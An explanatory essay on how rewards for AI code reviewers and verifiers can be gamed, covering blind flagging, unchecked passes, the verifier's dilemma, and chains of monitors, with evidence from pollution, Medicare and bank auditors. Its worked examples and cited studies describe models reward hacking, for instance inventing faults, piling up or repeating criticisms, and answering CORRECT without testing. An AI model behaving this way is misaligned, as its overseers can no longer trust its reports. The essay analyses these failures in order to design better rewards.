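# Monitors that report mismatches without checking: how rewards for verifiers fail, and how the validity of their flags can be measured

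## What does a monitor do, and what can its reward measure?

A monitor is a person or a model that inspects someone else's work and reports on it. Vehicle inspectors, auditors and journal referees are monitors, and so are the language models that AI developers now use to check code, mathematical proofs and the actions of other models. Papers on AI usually call such a model a verifier. Inspection takes time, effort or computing power, and whoever commissions it usually sees only the report. A monitor can therefore sometimes earn its reward by writing the right sort of report without doing the inspection. How easily it can do so depends on what the reward measures.

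Software companies use models to monitor code every day. At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of models that reviews nearly every pull request at the company and costs customers $15 to $25 for a typical review.

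### A reviewer and a hundred programs

Suppose a code reviewer, human or model, receives 100 programs, each with a short statement of what the program has to do. Five of the programs are faulty, so the base rate of faults, q, is 5%. The reviewer does not know which five, and its reward depends on what it reports.

One of the five might be a small function that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used to test language models in *Honesty Is a Race*. The function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and step d, which is a + (n − 1)d, but the faulty version computes a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9.

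That discrepancy is a mismatch, meaning a real difference between a piece of work and what it claims or has to be. A check is an action that takes effort and would reveal the mismatch, in this case running the function on a few inputs or working through the formula by hand. A flag is a report that a mismatch exists. It is valid if the mismatch it describes is real, and blind if the reviewer issued it without doing the check. The verdict is the reviewer's overall judgment, pass or fail, without the reasons.

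A blind flag can still be valid, since a reviewer who writes "off by one" under every program that contains a subtraction will sometimes be right by luck. Invalid flags, in turn, don't always come from laziness. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a model that warned that an app might crash if it could not find a product. Code in another file already handled that case, so Copilot had grounds to withdraw the warning. The warning may have been a fair reading of the lines under review, but checking it required reading beyond them.

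### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a reviewer's flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are valid, and recall is the share of real mismatches that it flags. Suppose for the moment that a flag makes only the bare claim "this program has a fault". Here are four ways of handling the hundred programs (the figures for random flags are averages):

| Reviewer | Flags | Precision | Recall | Correct verdicts |
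|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | undefined | 0% | 95% |
| Flags 20 at random | 20 | 5% | 20% | 77% |
| Checks, finds 4 faults, raises 2 false alarms | 6 | 67% | 80% | 97% |

The last column shows a problem with rewarding correct verdicts, since the reviewer who did the work scores only two percentage points higher than the one who never opened a file. Recall alone is no safer, because flagging everything maximises it. Precision exposes the blind reviewers. If flags don't have to name a fault, blind ones are on average only as precise as the base rate of 5%, however many there are. If they do, precision is lower still, because some blind flags on the five faulty programs will name the wrong fault.

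A reward that needs a single number can use the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. The flag-everything reviewer scores about 10% and the diligent one about 73%. GitHub's ReviewBench, a public test for AI code reviewers with 219 pull requests from 187 repositories, reports all three measures. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), ReviewBench users can also shift the weight between finding faults and avoiding false alarms.

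How much weight to give precision over recall depends on who reads the flags. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision. They value a flag as the probability that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of verifying it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a caught fault saves ten hours, verifying a flag takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The flag-everything reviewer then loses its reader nearly half an hour per flag, while the diligent one saves six hours per flag.

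This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which five programs are faulty, but real code doesn't come with a list of its faults. GitHub built one for ReviewBench by collecting candidate faults from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, and assessing them against a common rubric. The reviewer being tested may still find a real fault that is missing from the list, so a second set of scores uses an AI judge to rate the extra findings. This is fairer to the reviewer, but it makes the measured precision depend on the judge.

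### Flags, verdicts and reasons

A reward can measure the number of flags, the correctness of the verdict, or the validity of the stated reason. Counting flags requires only the report. Scoring verdicts requires knowing whether each program should pass or fail. Scoring reasons requires someone to check whether the fault is where the reviewer said it was, which is much of the work the reviewer was supposed to do.

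Suppose the reviewer files this report on the progression function: "Faulty. It crashes when the step d is zero." The report adds one to the flag count. Its verdict is correct, but its reason is false. When d = 0, the function returns a, which is the right answer, and no other value of d gives the right answer. A programmer who trusts the report will add a guard against zero and ship the code with the faulty (n − 2) still in it.

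A model can reach the right verdict while misreporting the errors in what it judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to pick the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the right answer because it was better structured, but declared both answers factually correct, whereas the human annotator had marked the other one down for historical errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in grading proofs, where a model rewarded for predicting the right score can receive full reward while naming faults that do not exist.

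The figures that developers publish about their reviewers vary in how closely they measure validity. Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, which is close to a count of flags. It also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This figure comes closer to measuring validity, but it depends on engineers checking each finding and marking the bad ones. At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but an author may change code just to clear a comment, or postpone acting on a valid one. GitHub's estimates for Copilot come closest to the definitions above. In its middle tier, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, and the reviewers caught 61% of issues.

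### Rewards that a monitor can game

*Reward hacking* usually means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task, and it doesn't require any intent to cheat. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an illustration from 2016, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras. The equivalent for the code reviewer rewarded per flag is to flag all 100 programs. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in training when they first rewarded their model by recall, which is how many of the points in a human critique its own critique covered. The model learned to pile up criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. They changed to F1, which also counts precision, but late in long training runs the model began repeating identical criticisms. They then instructed the model that scored the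 critiques to check for repetition first.

Such training uses reinforcement learning. A model produces an attempt, a reward function scores it, and an update makes well-scored attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues, Bottman and Oblomkov, and Shao and colleagues all use a variant called GRPO, in which the model writes several attempts at the same item and the update compares each attempt's score with the group average. Suppose a model writes eight reports on the progression function. Three pass the function and five call it faulty. Of those five, two name the (n − 2) and three invent a crash. If a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the group average is 0.625, and each of the five "faulty" reports scores 0.375 above it. The update therefore reinforces the three inventions exactly as strongly as the two real findings. If inventions are also easier to produce, nothing in this reward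 discourages them.

Human inspectors skip checks because checking is tedious. A trained model can have other reasons to skip them, one of which is that checking uses tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can write only so many tokens in one attempt, and developers often penalize long answers as well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a family of rewards that combine accuracy with such a penalty. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, found that what amounts to a small penalty per token shortened their models' reasoning and preserved accuracy, so a length penalty need not do harm. For a monitor, however, accuracy often means accuracy of the verdict, and a reviewer that stopped checking but kept guessing well would score just as well. Trębacz and colleagues also found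 that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs on a small token budget, and that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. If other reviewers behave the same way, a length penalty mainly discourages the work that separates real faults from imagined ones.

The other disadvantage of checking is that it can fail. Bottman and Oblomkov let a model answer CORRECT, which is rewarded without any test, or BUGGY together with an input on which the program breaks, which is rewarded only if the input works. Before reinforcement learning, one of their code models produced a working input in 73.5% of its attempts on faulty programs. If both answers carry a reward of 1, an honest attempt on a faulty program therefore earns 0.735 on average, while an unchecked CORRECT earns 1. Training under that reward favours the unchecked answer even if both answers are equally long. Here a monitor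 that guesses without checking stays silent, whereas in the earlier cases it raised a flag. Which of the two a monitor drifts towards depends on how each is rewarded.

### What a bad monitor costs

Flags take longer to check than to produce. In a study by the security firm Forescout, which Help Net Security also reports, automated analysis of networking software produced 312 candidate vulnerabilities in about 10 hours. Validating them took about 80 more hours, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate, and confirmed 99. At that rate, if the reviewer flags all 100 programs, its reader needs 25 hours to find five faults, the same as with no reviewer.

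In response, readers stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues write that a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". They offer this as a lesson from deployment rather than a measured result, but others who run such systems have the same worry. Uber calls false positives the main challenge of AI code review and attributes them partly to comments the model made up and partly to valid points that do not matter. At GitHub's Security Lab, a researcher validates every AI finding and attaches a demonstration of the bug before reporting it to the maintainers of the affected software. Peter Stöckli, who works there, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that the aim is to keep the burden of false positives on the lab's side. He credits this care, along with help on the fix itself, for a 95% fix rate. The arrangement spares the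 maintainers but still requires a person to recheck each finding.

When developers use a verifier to train a generator, the model that writes the code or proofs, the verifier's score is the generator's reward, so it shapes what the generator learns whether or not it is right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that if the verifier rejects a correct answer, training penalises the generator for behaviour that deserved a reward. Accepting wrong answers also does damage. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from a faulty verifier rose while its accuracy fell.

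Trębacz and colleagues tolerate false alarms more in training than in deployment, because the priority in training is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They add that a generator over-optimised against an over-sensitive check may produce overly cautious or stylised work. Tolerating false alarms seems reasonable when they are random. It is harder to defend when the verifier repeatedly reports the same kind of nonexistent fault, since the generator will then learn to avoid something that isn't wrong.

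In the most directly relevant comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same generator twice, once on scores from a model rewarded only for its verdicts and once on scores from a model also rewarded for its reasons. Four other language models then compared the two generators' answers. On average, the generator trained with the verdict-only scorer won 39% of the comparisons and the other won 52%, with the rest tied. All four judges preferred the second generator overall, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the judges were themselves models and the margin ranged from under 6 points with two of them to about 23 with another.

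## When does flagging without checking pay more than checking?

A reviewer that receives a program can check it and report what it finds, flag it without looking, or pass it without looking. Which option pays best depends on the base rate q and on three amounts. A check costs c, a rewarded flag earns w, and a flag that the payer finds invalid costs the reviewer L. Assume for now that a check always settles the matter, and that a flag doesn't have to name the fault. The average payoffs per program are then:

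| What the payer rewards | Check | Flag blind | Pass blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | qw − c | w | 0 |
| Valid flags, after judging every flag | qw − c | qw − (1 − q)L | 0 |
| Every flag that doesn't fail an audit, with a share a audited | qw − c | qw + (1 − q)[(1 − a)w − aL] | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | w − c | qw | (1 − q)w |

The examples below keep the 5% base rate of the hundred programs and set c = 1 and, unless stated otherwise, w = 30.

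### Paying for flags

A payer who rewards every flag gets no checks, because a blind flag earns 30 and a check earns an average of 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5. Raising the reward w widens the gap. Making checks free would not help either, because a reviewer who honestly passes the 95 sound programs gives up 30 on each.

Suppose someone judges every flag, and the reviewer earns w for each valid one and loses L for each invalid one. Checking beats silence if qw exceeds c, so here w must exceed 20. Checking beats blind flagging if (1 − q)L exceeds c, because both strategies earn w on the faulty programs but only blind flagging loses L on the sound ones. Here L must exceed about 1.05, slightly more than the cost of one check. The payer must meet both conditions, because raising L doesn't make checking better than silence, and raising w doesn't make it better than blind flagging. With w = 10 and L = 100,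 for example, the reviewer does best by staying silent, since checking and blind flagging both lose on average.

Blind flagging earns less reward if a flag has to name the fault. Suppose a blind guess on a faulty program names the right fault one time in five. Without any penalty, blind flagging then earns 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.3, less than the 0.5 from checking.

### Auditing some of the flags

To save the expense of judging every flag, suppose the payer audits a random share a of them and pays for the rest unseen. An invalid flag earns w if it escapes the audit and costs L if it doesn't, so its average cost is aL − (1 − a)w. Checking beats blind flagging if that average cost, multiplied by the share of sound programs, exceeds c. Rearranged, the condition is

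a > (w + c/(1 − q)) / (w + L).

With L = 30, the payer has to audit about 52% of flags. With L = 270, about 10% is enough. To audit only one flag in a hundred, the payer needs a penalty of about 3,075, more than a hundred times the payment for a flag. Few employees could pay that. Blockchain schemes, which run on networks of strangers' computers, enforce penalties by requiring deposits from participants, and these deposits also have to grow as audits become rarer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, criticise a scheme called Proof-of-Sampling because its low rate of challenges forces verifiers to stake a lot.

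Most of this burden comes from paying for flags that nobody has examined. If the payer audits one flag in ten, pays 300 for each flag that passes, and pays nothing for unaudited ones, an honest reviewer earns the same on average as before, and the penalty only has to exceed about 10.5. But nine out of ten valid flags then earn nothing, which an employee may not accept.

Rare, heavy penalties can also fail in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes eight reports on a sound program, five of them blind flags and three honest passes, and the developer audits one flag in ten with L = 270. In 59% of such groups no flag is audited, and the update reinforces all five. If the update uses plain differences from the group average, the occasional loss of 270 offsets this. But GRPO in its common form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which shrinks large penalties relative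 to small gains. In this example, a group with no audited flags pushes the model towards blind flagging more than six times as strongly as a group with one audited flag pushes it away.

### Paying for the verdict

When the payer rewards correct verdicts, a reviewer can guess from any cue that predicts the verdict instead of checking. If the cue is right with probability g, a guess earns gw on average and a perfect check earns w − c, so checking adds (1 − g)w before its cost. The base rate is one such cue, and a reviewer who relies on it by passing everything has g = 0.95. With w = 30, a check then adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which just repays its cost. If the reviewer also notices that faulty programs tend to be long and uncommented, and g rises to 0.98, a check adds 0.6, which is less than its cost, and the reviewer stops checking.

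A verifier that doesn't check does best in this example by passing every program, but training data can reverse that. A developer who wants a verifier to see plenty of faults might collect a weak model's attempts at hard problems. Suppose 80 of every 100 such programs are faulty. Flagging all of them gives the right verdict 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 24 out of a possible 30. Checking perfectly would add 6, but a model early in training can't do that. If its honest attempts reach the right verdict 82% of the time, checking adds only 0.6 and subtracts 1, so training favours flagging everything. On ordinary code, where most programs are sound, flagging everything nearly always gives the wrong verdict.

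If a training set has equal numbers of faulty and sound programs, a monitor that flags every program or none is right only half the time. This balance removes the base rate as a cue but leaves all the others. For example, if the faulty programs come from a weaker model with a recognisable style, the style alone can often predict the correct verdict.

### Checks that go wrong

Real checks miss faults and raise false alarms, which limits how large the penalty can be. The diligent reviewer in the hundred-program example finds four of the five faults and raises two false alarms. At w = 30, checking earns it 0.2 per program before penalties, and it raises an invalid flag on 2% of programs. Checking beats silence only if the reviewer loses less than 10 on average per invalid flag, and it beats blind flagging only if that loss exceeds about 1.4. With L = 30, auditing between 52% and 67% of flags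 keeps the average loss in this range. With L = 270, the audit rate must be between 10.5% and 13.3%. A payer who chose the heavy penalty and audited 20% of flags to be safe would teach a diligent reviewer to stay silent. A comparable threshold exists in reinforcement learning, where Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding model could either answer CORRECT without checking or submit a bug report that might fail its test.

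### The verifier's dilemma

The condition that qw must exceed c gets harder to meet as the inspected work improves. With c = 1, the payment for a valid flag must exceed 20 at a base rate of 5%, 1,000 at 0.1%, and a million if one program in a million is faulty. If the budget is limited, there is a base rate below which nobody has a reason to check. Once nobody checks, producers can again do careless or dishonest work without being caught.

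Computer scientists identified this problem in Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants, called miners, competed to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. The protocol required miners to check every transaction but paid them only for adding a block. A miner could therefore get ahead by skipping transactions that took a long time to check, as Jain, Saxena and colleagues explain in *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016). Luu, Teutsch and colleagues had named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Jain and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the second row of the table, in which challengers earn a reward for finding an error and lose a deposit if they challenge a correct solution. This discourages blind challenges, but a challenger still earns nothing when there is no error to find. To guarantee correct results, Jain and colleagues therefore assume that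 at least one participant will check the whole solution, or that a fixed fraction will check parts of it.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem about a prover, who submits work, and one or more verifiers. It has three premises:

- A verifier's report is binary, such as "Success" or "Fail".
- Verification of an honest proof always gives "Success".
- Honest verification has a positive cost.

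Under these premises, no scheme of rewards and penalties has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. A pure strategy involves no random choices.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifier are both honest. Every check would come out as "Success", so the verifier would always report "Success". A verifier who reported "Success" without checking would receive the same payments and save the cost of checking. The verifier would therefore gain by not checking, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium. This holds whatever the size of the payments, so a bigger reward can't fix the scheme.

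A lazy verifier can copy an honest one because the report contains so little. If verifiers had to report something that varied between sound programs and that only a check could reveal, the lazy verifier could no longer do this. Several blockchain schemes therefore include deliberate mismatches or other markers for verifiers to find.

Without such additions, both sides randomise in equilibrium. Suppose the prover gains b if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses F if the verifier catches it, and suppose invalid flags cost enough to rule out blind flagging. The verifier randomises only if checking pays the same as passing a proof without checking. This requires qw = c, so mismatches occur at the rate c/w. The prover is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the verifier checks with probability b/(b + F). With c = 1 and w = 30, one proof in thirty contains a mismatch. Doubling w halves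 that rate, but no finite payment brings it to zero. Zhao, Chen and Zhou cite opML, a protocol for verifying the output of machine-learning models on a blockchain, as a scheme that ends up in this kind of equilibrium.

Economists call this an inspection game, and an early paper on the subject, by Dresher in 1962, dealt with arms-control agreements. A harsher punishment F for the prover leaves the rate of cheating at c/w and reduces only the rate of checking. If b = 10 and F = 10, the verifier checks half the proofs, and 1.7% of all proofs contain a mismatch that nobody catches. If F rises to 90, the verifier checks one proof in ten, and the uncaught share rises to 3%. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a related result for an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. Raising the expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring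 the authority can induce. A low count can come from good behaviour under close monitoring or from a monitor who hardly looks, and when several levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest.

The equilibrium depends on the prover adjusting to the verifier, but the rate of accidental bugs doesn't respond to the verifier. If accidents alone keep the base rate above c/w, the verifier always does better by checking, and if they keep it below c/w, it never does. A generator in training is closer to the strategic prover, because its updates favour whatever the verifier lets through.

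### Who makes the monitor look?

Alchian and Demsetz ask the same question about firms in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They consider two men lifting cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each has a reason to slack, and the team can gain by appointing a monitor. To stop the monitor from slacking too, they propose giving that person whatever the team earns after paying everyone else. For the code reviewer, this replaces the payment w with the damage that a missed fault does to the reviewer's own business. False alarms then waste the reviewer's own money, so flagging without checking is no longer profitable. The dilemma at low base rates remains, but skipping checks is sensible when the expected damage is below c. However, many monitors, such as emissions inspectors and journal referees, can't own the result.

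In Tirole's 1986 model, an employer pays a supervisor to find out an agent's production costs, and the agent can bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. According to Baliga's summary in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, hiring the supervisor is profitable if the evidence is "hard", meaning that the supervisor can hide it but the employer can verify it. Hard evidence rules out blind flags, since a supervisor can't produce it without having found something, but the supervisor can still stay silent. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add a cost of supervision to the model and let the agent pay the supervisor in advance not to look. To prevent this, the employer has to widen the gap between the wage for an empty report and the wage for a report with evidence, which amounts to raising w. Baliga shows that a supervisor is still worth hiring when nobody can verify the evidence, even if all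 three parties can collude, so hard evidence is helpful but not essential in this setting.

Both approaches leave someone at the top whom nobody watches. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, takes the problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. If second-level guardians watch the first level, somebody has to watch the second, and so on without end. Hurwicz also explains that a scheme that looks sound on paper can fail because its designer often considers only the moves that the rules allow, while players can make others. Blind flagging is a typical example of such an overlooked move. In Hurwicz's sense, rules are successfully enforced when breaking them is less attractive than keeping them.

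Hurwicz was nonetheless fairly optimistic. He judged from what he called "casual empiricism" that many rules work reasonably well. Some need no guardian because a device enforces them, such as one that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. He thought others work because of "intervenors", the rare people with influence who care about the rules and restrain the guardians below them.

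### A chain of monitors

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers the case with no intervenors. The first monitor can investigate a possible crime at cost c or skip the investigation, and then either accuses the suspect or reports nothing. If the first monitor accuses, a second investigates whether the accusation was based on any evidence. If the second accuses the first of making it up, a third investigates the second, and so on. An accusation without evidence counts as wrongful even if the suspect is guilty, so it corresponds to a blind flag. An investigation uncovers wrongdoing with probability λ < 1.

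Let monitor n earn Rₙ for an accusation and pay a fine Pₙ if the next monitor accuses him in turn. Honest monitoring has to survive two temptations:

1. A monitor who accuses blindly collects Rₙ for certain but pays Pₙ only if the next monitor accuses him. Since an honest successor sometimes misses wrongdoing, Pₙ has to be larger than Rₙ to deter him.
2. A monitor who catches monitor n can report him and collect Rₙ₊₁, or take a bribe to keep quiet. If the fine Pₙ is larger than that reward, both gain from the bribe. So Rₙ₊₁ has to be at least as large as Pₙ.

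Together these give Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Pₙ > Rₙ, so each reward has to exceed the one before. If λ = 0.8 and every successor investigates, rewards have to grow by at least 25% at each link, so a reward of 30 grows to at least 279 after ten links and about 2,600 after twenty. Strulovici proves that if rewards have a ceiling, they would still have to grow by at least some fixed factor above 1 at each link, and would eventually exceed it. Some monitor therefore has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor before him then has nothing to gain from honesty either, and the same applies to each earlier monitor, so none of them investigates honestly.

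The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and care only about average gains and losses, and that neighbours can strike corrupt bargains. In the basic model, a report of "nothing found" ends the chain. An extension lets the chain continue after such a report, but the result then holds only if detection is weaker, with λ below one half in the simplest case.

Reaching the ceiling can also take many links. With c = 1, λ = 0.8 and a ceiling of 1,000, the proof guarantees a growth factor of only about 1.0002, and at that rate it would take about 17,500 links to grow from 30 to 1,000. Real hierarchies have a handful of levels, and their problem is simpler: nobody checks the last monitor. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) illustrates this with an athlete's two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the second sample uses up the last evidence and can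 report whatever suits it. The first laboratory then gains nothing by being truthful, because the report that might confirm or contradict its own doesn't depend on what is in the blood.

The premise that verifiers can bribe each other is the weakest one for trained models. Two separately trained verifiers have no obvious way to bribe each other, and without bribes the reward at one link doesn't have to exceed the fine at the link before. Models that share a reward might still learn to cover for each other without bribes. Even if they don't, the last verifier in the chain still needs a reward that depends on whether its reports are correct.

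Other ways of paying or organizing monitors avoid part of the problem. Sanyal (1998) found that rewarding tax auditors for the evasion they detect cannot keep reports truthful in the long run, however large the hierarchy of auditors, but rewarding them for the tax collected can. Hurwicz proposed arranging monitors in a circle, so that A also monitors the people who monitor him. Strulovici objects that this gives monitors indirect control over their own monitors and makes collusion easier. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) proposes a contract that makes the monitor answerable for monitoring, though Strulovici considers it vulnerable to corruption between the payer and the monitored agent. Investigators could also report simultaneously, but they might agree on a story beforehand, and someone would have to monitor the authority that compares their reports.

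One honest investigator later in the chain can be enough to keep earlier monitors truthful, because the payer can compare their reports with the investigator's. Even if the monitors believe only with probability p that the investigator is honest, rewards and punishments of order 1/p can still keep them truthful. The audit formula has the same tradeoff, since a tenth as many audits requires roughly ten times the combined stake w + L.

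Strulovici's 2020 paper also shows that self-interested investigators can be enough when checking doesn't use up the evidence. A mathematical proof can be reread many times, so the payer can reward investigators whom later findings support and punish those whom later findings contradict. Code can be reread too, which makes the validity of a flag easier to settle than the result of a blood test. It is harder to establish afterwards whether a human reviewer did the check, because rereading the code reveals only whether the flag was right.

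## What happened when human inspectors were paid for what they reported?

The payoffs in the last section matter only if real monitors respond to them. The strongest evidence on this comes from pollution auditors in India, because researchers changed their pay at random. These auditors gained by passing everything. The rest of the evidence comes from monitors that could gain by flagging: firms that audit hospital bills in the United States, banks that report suspicious transactions, and people who report security bugs to a software project.

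### Pollution auditors who didn't measure

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution have to send the state regulator an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings. Normally the plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The plant wants readings below the legal limits, and an auditor who supplies them can expect more work.

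Many auditors seem to have submitted reports without taking complete measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to audit, but the regulator trusted the reports so little that its review was mostly a formality. In the audit formula, the penalty L was large but the audit rate a was close to zero.

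Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test other rules at 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant a random auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% in advance.
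- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the last rule, a few repeat measurements could lead to a large penalty, because an auditor's accuracy on them set the fee for every audit. An auditor with ten plants in the scheme who fell from the top group to the bottom one would lose 175,000 rupees, or almost four average fees, even though no auditor had to put down a deposit.

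Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent measurements. The first two rows below cover particulate matter (dust and soot from the boiler chimney), and the last covers all pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
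|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with the colleges' | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit at some plants with very low emissions, even though accurate readings would have pleased the client more. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. If so, at least some false readings came from auditors who hadn't measured, rather than from auditors who had found a violation and hidden it.

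The new rules removed about 80% of the false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

It is less clear which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers applied them together and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, but it comes from a comparison over time, and something else may have changed in the same season. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent their readings if nobody repeated the measurements,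 and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the limits. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but usually took severe action against one that exceeded it tenfold. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowered the estimate to 0.11.

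These auditors erred by passing plants, so the trial is only indirect evidence about monitors who flag too much. Repeat measurement should catch both kinds of error, because an invented violation differs from the colleges' reading just as an invented pass does. Random assignment and central payment are less relevant, because they remove the influence of a client who wants a pass, while a monitor paid per flag is responding to the payer. The equivalent remedy for that monitor is a flat fee. This removes the reason to prefer a flag but gives the monitor no reason to look, so it needs to be combined with repeat measurement or something similar.

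Pollution auditing also has an advantage over many kinds of inspection, because its readings are numbers, which are hard to guess accurately without measuring. If the colleges had compared only passes and fails, an auditor under the old rules who passed every reading would have agreed with them 56% of the time. However, the accuracy formula averaged positive and negative differences across pollutants, so an auditor could offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another.

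### Auditors paid a share of what they recover

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays private firms to look for mistakes in hospital claims it has already paid. A firm reviews a claim by hand and may conclude, for example, that a hospital stay was unnecessary. Medicare then takes the money back and the firm receives a share, known as a contingency fee. Firms bid for regions, so a hospital can't choose a lenient auditor. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of all hospital admissions.

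The firm is paid per flag, and the main safeguard is the hospital's right to appeal. If the hospital wins, the firm has to return its fee. This reduces the reward for invalid flags but can't make them unprofitable on its own. In the last section's terms, the firm loses w when an appeal succeeds, but L is zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm earns $1,000 for each finding, and that hospitals appeal half of the wrong findings and win 80% of those appeals. The firm then keeps its fee on 60% of its wrong findings, so each one earns it $600 on average before expenses. To bring that average to zero, Medicare would have to take back the fee and charge the firm another $1,500 for each reversal. Capping the number of claims a firm may audit would also help, because each wrong finding would use up an audit that could have produced a correct one.

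Appeals are also a poor measure of accuracy. A hospital chooses which findings to contest, and it may accept a wrong one if an appeal would cost more than the claim is worth. Few reversals could mean that the auditors are accurate or that hospitals have given up. A high rate of successful appeals doesn't prove that most findings are wrong either, since hospitals have reason to contest the weakest ones. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by choosing readings at random. Medicare could do the same by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of findings, whether or not the hospital objected.

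The programme's effect on spending is clearer. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimates that each dollar Medicare spent on this monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, rather than from money that Medicare took back. Shi found no evidence that this harmed patients' health, and concludes that the audits mainly discouraged low-value care.

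This result is good for a scheme that pays for flags, but it doesn't show whether the flags were valid. A hospital might reduce the number of short stays because auditors correctly identify unnecessary ones, or because it expects a dispute over any short stay, justified or not. The lack of harm to patients makes the first explanation more plausible. Even so, a programme can save money overall while taking back many payments that hospitals had earned.

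Hospitals also bear part of the cost. In an earlier draft, Shi (2021) estimated that they spent $216 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Much of the rise in administrative costs came at the start and included technology for assessing whether care was medically necessary. Some hospitals were therefore paying to check their own decisions before an auditor did, and not just to dispute an auditor's findings, which is what a monitoring programme should encourage.

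### Banks that report too much

Banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering, and government agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank earns nothing for a report, but it can be fined for failing to report a laundering case. If useless reports carry no penalty, a bank that is unsure is better off reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how excessive fines lead banks to also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the reports less informative.

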